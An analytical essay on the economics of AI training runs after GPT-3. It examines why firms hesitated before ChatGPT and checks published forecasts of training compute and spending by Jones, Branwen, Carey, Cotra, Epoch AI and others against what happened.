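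Jones had called GPT-3's economic value obvious, but the people being asked to pay disagreed. They were arguably just being careful. The $300 million that Microsoft refused in 2017 would have paid for a better Dota 2-playing system, and nothing in Altman's request suggested a product like ChatGPT. Investors who look for risky bets were also wary. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's $1 billion made up 85% of what the partners in OpenAI's new for-profit company had contributed, so everyone else had put in only about $180 million. The cap on profits may have discouraged some investors, though Hood thought it was so high that it was almost meaningless.

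Caution was a poor reason not to try a training run ten times the size of GPT-3 in 2020, when the scaling laws were public and the cost was about $50 million. It is a good reason to refuse $300 million for a video game, and a fair one to hesitate over $1 billion for a language model. Doubts about scaling and the lack of a product probably combined to discourage the $50 million run, since an executive who was unsure whether a larger model would be better, and did not know who would buy it, had little reason to approve even a modest experiment.

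### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it reached 100 million users within two months. By the end of January, Altman told Nadella that ChatGPT had six million daily users, the most OpenAI could serve, and that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. On 1 February OpenAI began selling subscriptions at $20 a month.

ChatGPT provided little new evidence about scaling. Altman described it as a "research preview" of existing technology. In notes added to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern Branwen calls it a somewhat improved version of a model OpenAI already offered, with a more convenient website. Branwen thinks nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw how popular it would be. The large firms therefore learned much more from ChatGPT about demand than about whether a bigger network would work better. Their strong reaction suggests they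 had doubted the demand at least as much as the technology.

Some of the spending often credited to ChatGPT began before its release. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 three months earlier, and Microsoft had been discussing its $10 billion investment since at least that summer. ChatGPT's success made the investment easier to defend.

The change was greater at Google. Branwen calls ChatGPT the "Sputnik moment" that GPT-3 had failed to be. Branwen thinks it frightened the large firms into releasing models they had held back, which Branwen had not expected. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, ordered Brain and DeepMind to merge and told the new laboratory, Google DeepMind, to focus on Gemini, a rival to ChatGPT. According to Branwen, this ended work on a successor to Gato, a single DeepMind network that could play games, control a robot and hold a conversation.

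The April 2023 merger put the researchers under one management and removed one cause of the competition for chips that Sutskever had described in 2017. Eight months later Google DeepMind announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the first known model trained with more than 100 times GPT-3's compute, and released it in February 2024. Google had owned the chips and employed the researchers for years, and it had published the basic design years earlier, so the speed of its response suggests that management decisions had caused much of the delay.

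### What executives have said since

In July 2024 Pichai told investors that for Google the risk of underinvesting in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. Zuckerberg argued similarly in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate for Meta, but that being too slow was the greater risk. At Li's price, $200 billion would pay for more than 40,000 training runs like GPT-3's.

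Both men were defending budgets they had already approved, and Zuckerberg was also trying to recruit researchers who wanted as many chips as possible. Their argument is stronger for data centres than it would have been for a training run in 2020, because a firm can use surplus data centres for other services or rent them out, while a disappointing model leaves it with little to sell.

By 2026 executives were describing the new attitude as a success. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, praised Brin and his co-founder Larry Page for returning to work on AI, though both had great influence over his budget. Fortune (2026) credits them with helping the laboratory get the resources to train very large models. In court in May, Nadella said Microsoft's investments in OpenAI had "worked out well because we took the risk", as Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI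 Investment* (2026) reports. He conceded the return could just as easily have been zero.

Brin dates Google's mistake to 2017, but OpenAI did not publish its scaling laws until 2020, and in 2017 Sutskever himself was still betting on games. In the same talk, Brin regretted having launched Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles, before it was cheap and polished enough. He now calls it a mistake to have kept an unreliable chatbot in the laboratory, but a Google manager who had learned from Glass would have made the same decision.

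It is also uncertain whether the large bets have paid off. In January 2023, Microsoft's board received a memo that projected a $92 billion return on the company's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. By March 2025, Microsoft had collected roughly $9.5 billion in revenue through the relationship, according to Quartz (2026). A Microsoft executive testified that the company's total spending related to OpenAI, including data centres it can also use for other customers, would exceed $100 billion by June 2026. The revenue figure excludes Microsoft's stake of about 27% in OpenAI, and much of the eventual return depends on the value of that stake.

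## How forecasts of spending compared with what happened

Jones and Branwen made written forecasts, as did several people who thought the growth in spending would have to stop. There is now a long enough record of training runs to check most of these forecasts, although some forecasters gave no date or did not say exactly what they expected to grow.

### Jones's hundredfold projects

On 27 July 2020 Jones wrote that GPT-3 would trigger "100x larger projects at Google, Facebook and the like, with timelines measured in months". His calculations were in training compute and dollars, so compute is the fairest measure of "larger". He later said 18 months was the longest period he would call "months", which puts the deadline at the end of January 2022. By then the largest run anyone had announced, Megatron-Turing NLG, had used 2.7 times GPT-3's compute. Google DeepMind passed 100 times GPT-3's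 compute about 40 months after the post. Even if projects are counted from the day they start, nothing published since suggests that Google or Facebook had one of that size under way in 2021.

Nine months after the post, a commenter pointed this out and asked whether Jones had changed his mind. Jones replied that the post now seemed "shrill", that reality had "substantially undershot" his fears, and that he regretted not making more concrete predictions. He thought a hundredfold increase was now very unlikely within the 18 months, but still saw a "substantial chance of something 10x large being revealed".

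The revised forecast did not come true either, though on one reading it came close. If the 18 months are counted from the original post, the largest training run in that time again used 2.7 times GPT-3's compute. If they are counted from the reply, they end in about October 2022. By then Google had published PaLM, which used eight times GPT-3's compute, and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, which used 67 times but was not revealed until March 2023. Jones gave no probability for his "substantial chance", so the miss is weak evidence about his judgement.

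Jones traced the original error to his own reaction. GPT-3 had greatly changed his mind, and he had assumed that most people were reacting in roughly the same way. But he knew of nobody else who had abandoned their other work after GPT-3 to move into AI safety, even among the people he would have expected to. This fits with the fact that Microsoft's executives were asking for customers at the time. But it is only part of the explanation. Even if every executive had reacted as Jones did, the forecast would still have failed, because several firms would have tried to buy most of Nvidia's data-centre chips at once.

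### Branwen's predictions of 2020 and 2022

*The Scaling Hypothesis* by Branwen predicted that GPT-3 was unlikely to "kick off an 'arms race'", but didn't specify a period. The prediction fit the next two years well, when budgets hardly moved, but fit the years after ChatGPT badly. A fair number of organisations had already matched GPT-3 before ChatGPT, though they were not yet in an arms race.

A footnote to the essay has a date but is not really a forecast. If the compute of the largest runs went on doubling every 3.4 months, Branwen wrote, it would reach the level needed to match people at predicting text, 2.2 million times GPT-3's, after 6.3 years, "in 2027". The sum actually comes out a little earlier:

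log₂(2,200,000) × 3.4 months ≈ 21.1 × 3.4 ≈ 72 months, or May 2026

Branwen cited the date as a good reason to think the trend would break, and the trend did break. The largest known training run is still about 1,400 times too small. If the largest runs keep growing 4.2-fold a year, as they did between GPT-3 and Grok 4, one would reach the required size in about 2030.

In May 2022 Gwern Branwen wrote that he expected large models to become routine over the next two years, with "spending $10m on a model run an increasingly ordinary part of OPEX" (a firm's running costs). This was right and, if anything, cautious, since PaLM had cost roughly $16 million at rental prices a month earlier. By mid-2025 more than 30 models had probably used over 10^25 operations in training, which costs about $10 million even at Grok 4's low price per operation.

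Branwen also expected parameter counts to stop growing, with PaLM's 540 billion as the peak for dense models, because the Chinchilla results favoured more text over larger networks. A commenter on Jones's post extrapolated to models of 100 trillion parameters within two to four years. Branwen's forecast was closer, since Llama 3.1 used far more compute than PaLM but had fewer parameters.

Branwen wrongly predicted that the giants would be "too terrified of PR to deploy models in any directly power-user accessible fashion", and would use them out of sight to rank search results and answer questions. ChatGPT appeared six months later, and the giants followed. Branwen later added a note calling this "the most important wrong prediction", but does not feel bad about it, reasoning that nobody can predict a Sputnik moment.

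That excuse is reasonable for getting the date wrong, but less so for getting the direction wrong. In the same forecast, Branwen expected start-ups to produce the striking applications, but he did not ask what Google would do if one of them drew 100 million users.

### Forecasts that growth would have to stop

A different group of forecasters began with the 3.4-month doubling and asked how long anyone could pay for it. Ryan Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including experiments before the main run. Compute was growing tenfold a year, and the price of an operation was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (Carey treats the number of years per tenfold increase as a yearly rate in one step, which makes these periods 7% to 9% too long.)

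Carey then assumed a spending ceiling of $20 billion for a company, about the whole research budget of Amazon or Google, and $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, for the American government. He estimated that companies would reach their ceiling in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in 5 to 6. Specialised chips that made computing another thousand times cheaper would add 3 to 4 years, so he concluded that the trend could last "at most 3.5-10 years".

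No one has come near Carey's $20 billion limit. The most expensive known run, Grok 4, cost about 2.5% of that. The fast trend ended in about 2018, when companies could have paid for several more years of it. Carey had said that his figures were upper bounds and that the trend might stop sooner. Jones also said firms could afford a $1 billion project, but he gave a timetable for it.

Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a bolder forecast. Carey quotes him telling a US House committee in 2018 that "we expect this to continue for the next 5 years", using only proven hardware. Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 200,000-fold in five years. GPT-4, the largest known model at the end of that period, had used about 130 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero.

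Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, repeated Carey's exercise for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. At Google's rental prices, a training run on the trend line would have cost more than $450 million at the end of 2021. By October 2022 it would have cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion fusion laser, and by June 2026 more than the GDP of the United States. If the amount of computing a dollar bought doubled every four years, the cost would pass GDP only five months later. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend should "break within two to three years at the latest", if it had not done so already.

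By 2021, training compute had fallen behind the "AI and Compute" trend. That year, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* calculated that a training run on the trend line would need about 100 times GPT-3's compute and cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion, and nobody had attempted one. In January 2022, Lohn and Musser expected compute to keep growing, but more slowly, and progress to depend far more on efficient algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in computing. They advised American policymakers to prioritize talent over computing power.

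Between Megatron-Turing NLG in October 2021 and Grok 4 in July 2025, the compute used in the largest known training run grew about 580-fold, or 5.5-fold a year. This was slower than the earlier trend of 11.5-fold a year, so the prediction of slower growth was technically correct. But growth was much faster than between 2018 and 2021, and a reader who took the brief as a reason to expect modest runs would have been badly wrong.

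Lohn and Musser's estimate for a single model was more accurate. They defined "GPT-4" as a model with 100 times GPT-3's parameters, and calculated that training it would take at least 450,000 PFLOPS-days, or 7,600 GPUs running for a year, and cost about $200 million. GPT-4 actually took about 240,000 PFLOPS-days, and the leaked hardware figures are equivalent to roughly 6,500 GPUs running for a year. Their compute estimate was therefore within a factor of two, even though they had assumed a different kind of model. Their expectations about engineering were less accurate. They called the traffic between processors arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and cited experts who doubted that developers could split up the work much further. Megatron-Turing NLG had used 4,480 GPUs, but by the end of the year OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 25,000.

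### Cotra's spending path

In September 2020, Ajeya Cotra posted a draft report on "biological anchors" that tried to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. It compared the compute a developer could afford each year with several guesses, based on the brain and on evolution, of how much such an AI would need, so Cotra had to forecast the cost of the most expensive training run. According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, a comparison written mostly in early 2023, she expected that cost to be $20 million by the end of 2020, $80 million by the end of 2021 and $1 billion in 2025. After that, spending would double about every two years at first, then more slowly, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

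The early forecasts were much too high. The most expensive known training runs cost about $5 million in 2020 and about $6 million in 2021. Cotra argued that unreleased models might cost two to eight times as much as public ones, which could explain the gap for 2020 but not for 2021. The forecast for 2025 was much closer. Grok 4 cost $490 million, about half of what she expected, or 40% after adjusting for inflation since 2020.

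Cotra's forecast of compute was even more accurate than her forecast of spending, because two errors offset each other. She assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 operations in 2025, so a $1 billion training run would perform 4 × 10^26. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26. xAI spent half as much as Cotra had assumed but got two and a half times as many operations per dollar.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) described her spending path as a simple trendline that she had not thought much about. She now thought she had underestimated computing per dollar in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten. Carried forward to 2025, the corrected figure would have been almost four times too high for Grok 4, so it was no better as a guide to real training runs. She had also become slightly less confident of a $1 billion run by 2025, which was a change in the right direction. Writing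 a few months before ChatGPT came out, she was surprised that companies had not made more commercial use of language models, and took this as a small sign that the models were less impressive than they looked.

The participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, many of them chosen for their accurate forecasts on other subjects, were much less accurate. In the summer of 2022, their median estimate for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. OpenAI exceeded that in August 2022, when it finished the $40 million training run for GPT-4. Their median for 2030 was $100 million, and even the high end of their range, $250 million, was less than xAI spent on Grok 3 in early 2025. A commenter on the comparison was baffled by the forecasts because Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it as computing. Someone replied that the forecasts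 predated ChatGPT and were low but not ridiculous.

The comparison used $650 million for 2025, halfway between $1 billion and Cotra's more conservative $300 million, and described the choice as somewhat arbitrary. Of these figures, it was the closest to Grok 4's cost, though an estimate for GPT-4 was already available when it was chosen.

Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* (2022) extrapolated compute directly rather than spending, with a doubling every six months. It projected that the largest run in 2025 would use 7.9 × 10^25 operations, with a range from 2.1 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. At the start of 2025, the largest known run was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, which was within the range at 5 × 10^25. By July it was Grok 4's, at more than three times the upper limit. Epoch AI had labelled the numbers projections, not predictions. It also reran Carey's analysis with the slower doubling and found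 that the growth could last another 8 to 18 years.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026) finds that Cotra's forecast growth rates for spending and the price of computing were close to what happened, but that she underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected the compute needed for a given result to fall by a factor of about 1.3 a year, and the actual factor was about 3. That error was enough to put her central estimate for the arrival of transformative AI in the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten no longer considers plausible.

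### The $770 billion projection

Epoch AI made the most recent forecast around the start of 2026. It calculated that the five hyperscalers it tracks would spend $770 billion on capex that year if spending kept growing at the rate seen since GPT-4's release. It noted that the companies' own statements and analysts' projections pointed to slower growth. In January, guidance for the four firms other than Oracle came to about $640 billion. That guidance has since risen to between $720 billion and $740 billion, so Oracle would have to spend only $30 billion to $50 billion for the total to match the forecast. The final accounts will not appear until 2027, and Epoch AI's figure includes finance leases, but not every firm's guidance does. Still, the trend has so far been a better guide than the firms' January statements.

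### The scores together

The table lists the forecasts in order of date. Costs are for the final training run.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Brockman | Compute keeps doubling every 3.4 months for five years | About 130-fold growth, not 200,000-fold | Wrong |
| July 2018 | Carey | That trend lasts 3.5 to 10 years at most | It ended around 2018 | Right, but a very loose limit |
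| July 2020 | Jones | Projects 100 times larger within months | 2.7 times in 18 months; 100 times in about 40 | Wrong on timing |
| 2020 | Branwen | An arms race is unlikely (no date) | None until ChatGPT, then one began | Right for about two years |
| 2020 | Branwen | 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute by 2027, if the doubling holds | It did not hold; about 1,600 times so far | Condition not met |
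| September 2020 | Cotra | $20 million in 2020, $80 million in 2021, $1 billion in 2025 | About $5 million, $6 million and $490 million | Far too high, then within a factor of 2.5 |
| April 2021 | Jones | A substantial chance of a model ten times larger within 18 months | At most eight times; GPT-4 trained but secret | Missed |
| January 2022 | Lohn and Musser | The 3.4-month trend breaks within two to three years | It had already broken | Right, but easy |
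| May 2022 | Branwen | $10 million runs become ordinary | They did | Right |
| May 2022 | Branwen | The giants are too afraid to release models | They released them after ChatGPT | Wrong |
| Summer 2022 | Tournament median | $35 million by the end of 2024, $100 million by 2030 | $40 million in 2022, $340 million in early 2025 | Far too low |
| 2022 | Epoch AI | 7.9 × 10^25 operations in 2025 | 5 × 10^25 in January, 5 × 10^26 in July | Right in January, too low by July |
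| 2023 | *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* | $650 million by 2025 | $490 million | Close |
| Around the start of 2026 | Epoch AI | $770 billion of capex at five firms in 2026 | Guidance of $720 billion to $740 billion at four of them | Close so far |

The better forecasts mostly started from what firms had already spent or committed and assumed spending would keep growing at a moderate rate. Branwen predicted $10 million runs from chips the firms had already ordered, and Epoch AI based its $770 billion forecast on three years of accounts. Jones started from what firms could afford, which was a poor guide to when they would spend it. The tournament's forecasters expected hardly any growth. Jones's and Branwen's predictions about what executives would feel able to do pointed in opposite directions, and both did badly beyond about two years.

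This is thin evidence for a rule. The better forecasts were mostly made later, so they had more data behind them and less time to go wrong. Many of the forecasters knew one another's work, and a single event, the success of ChatGPT, decided several of the results. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT two years later, Cotra's $1 billion forecast might look as overstated as Jones's post, and Branwen's prediction that the technology giants would be timid might have come true.

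Some of the accurate forecasts could also have been lucky. Suppose someone had guessed the cost of 2025's largest training run at random between $10 million and $10 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely. The guess would have had about a 27% chance of being within a factor of 2.5 of Grok 4's cost, as Cotra's forecast was.
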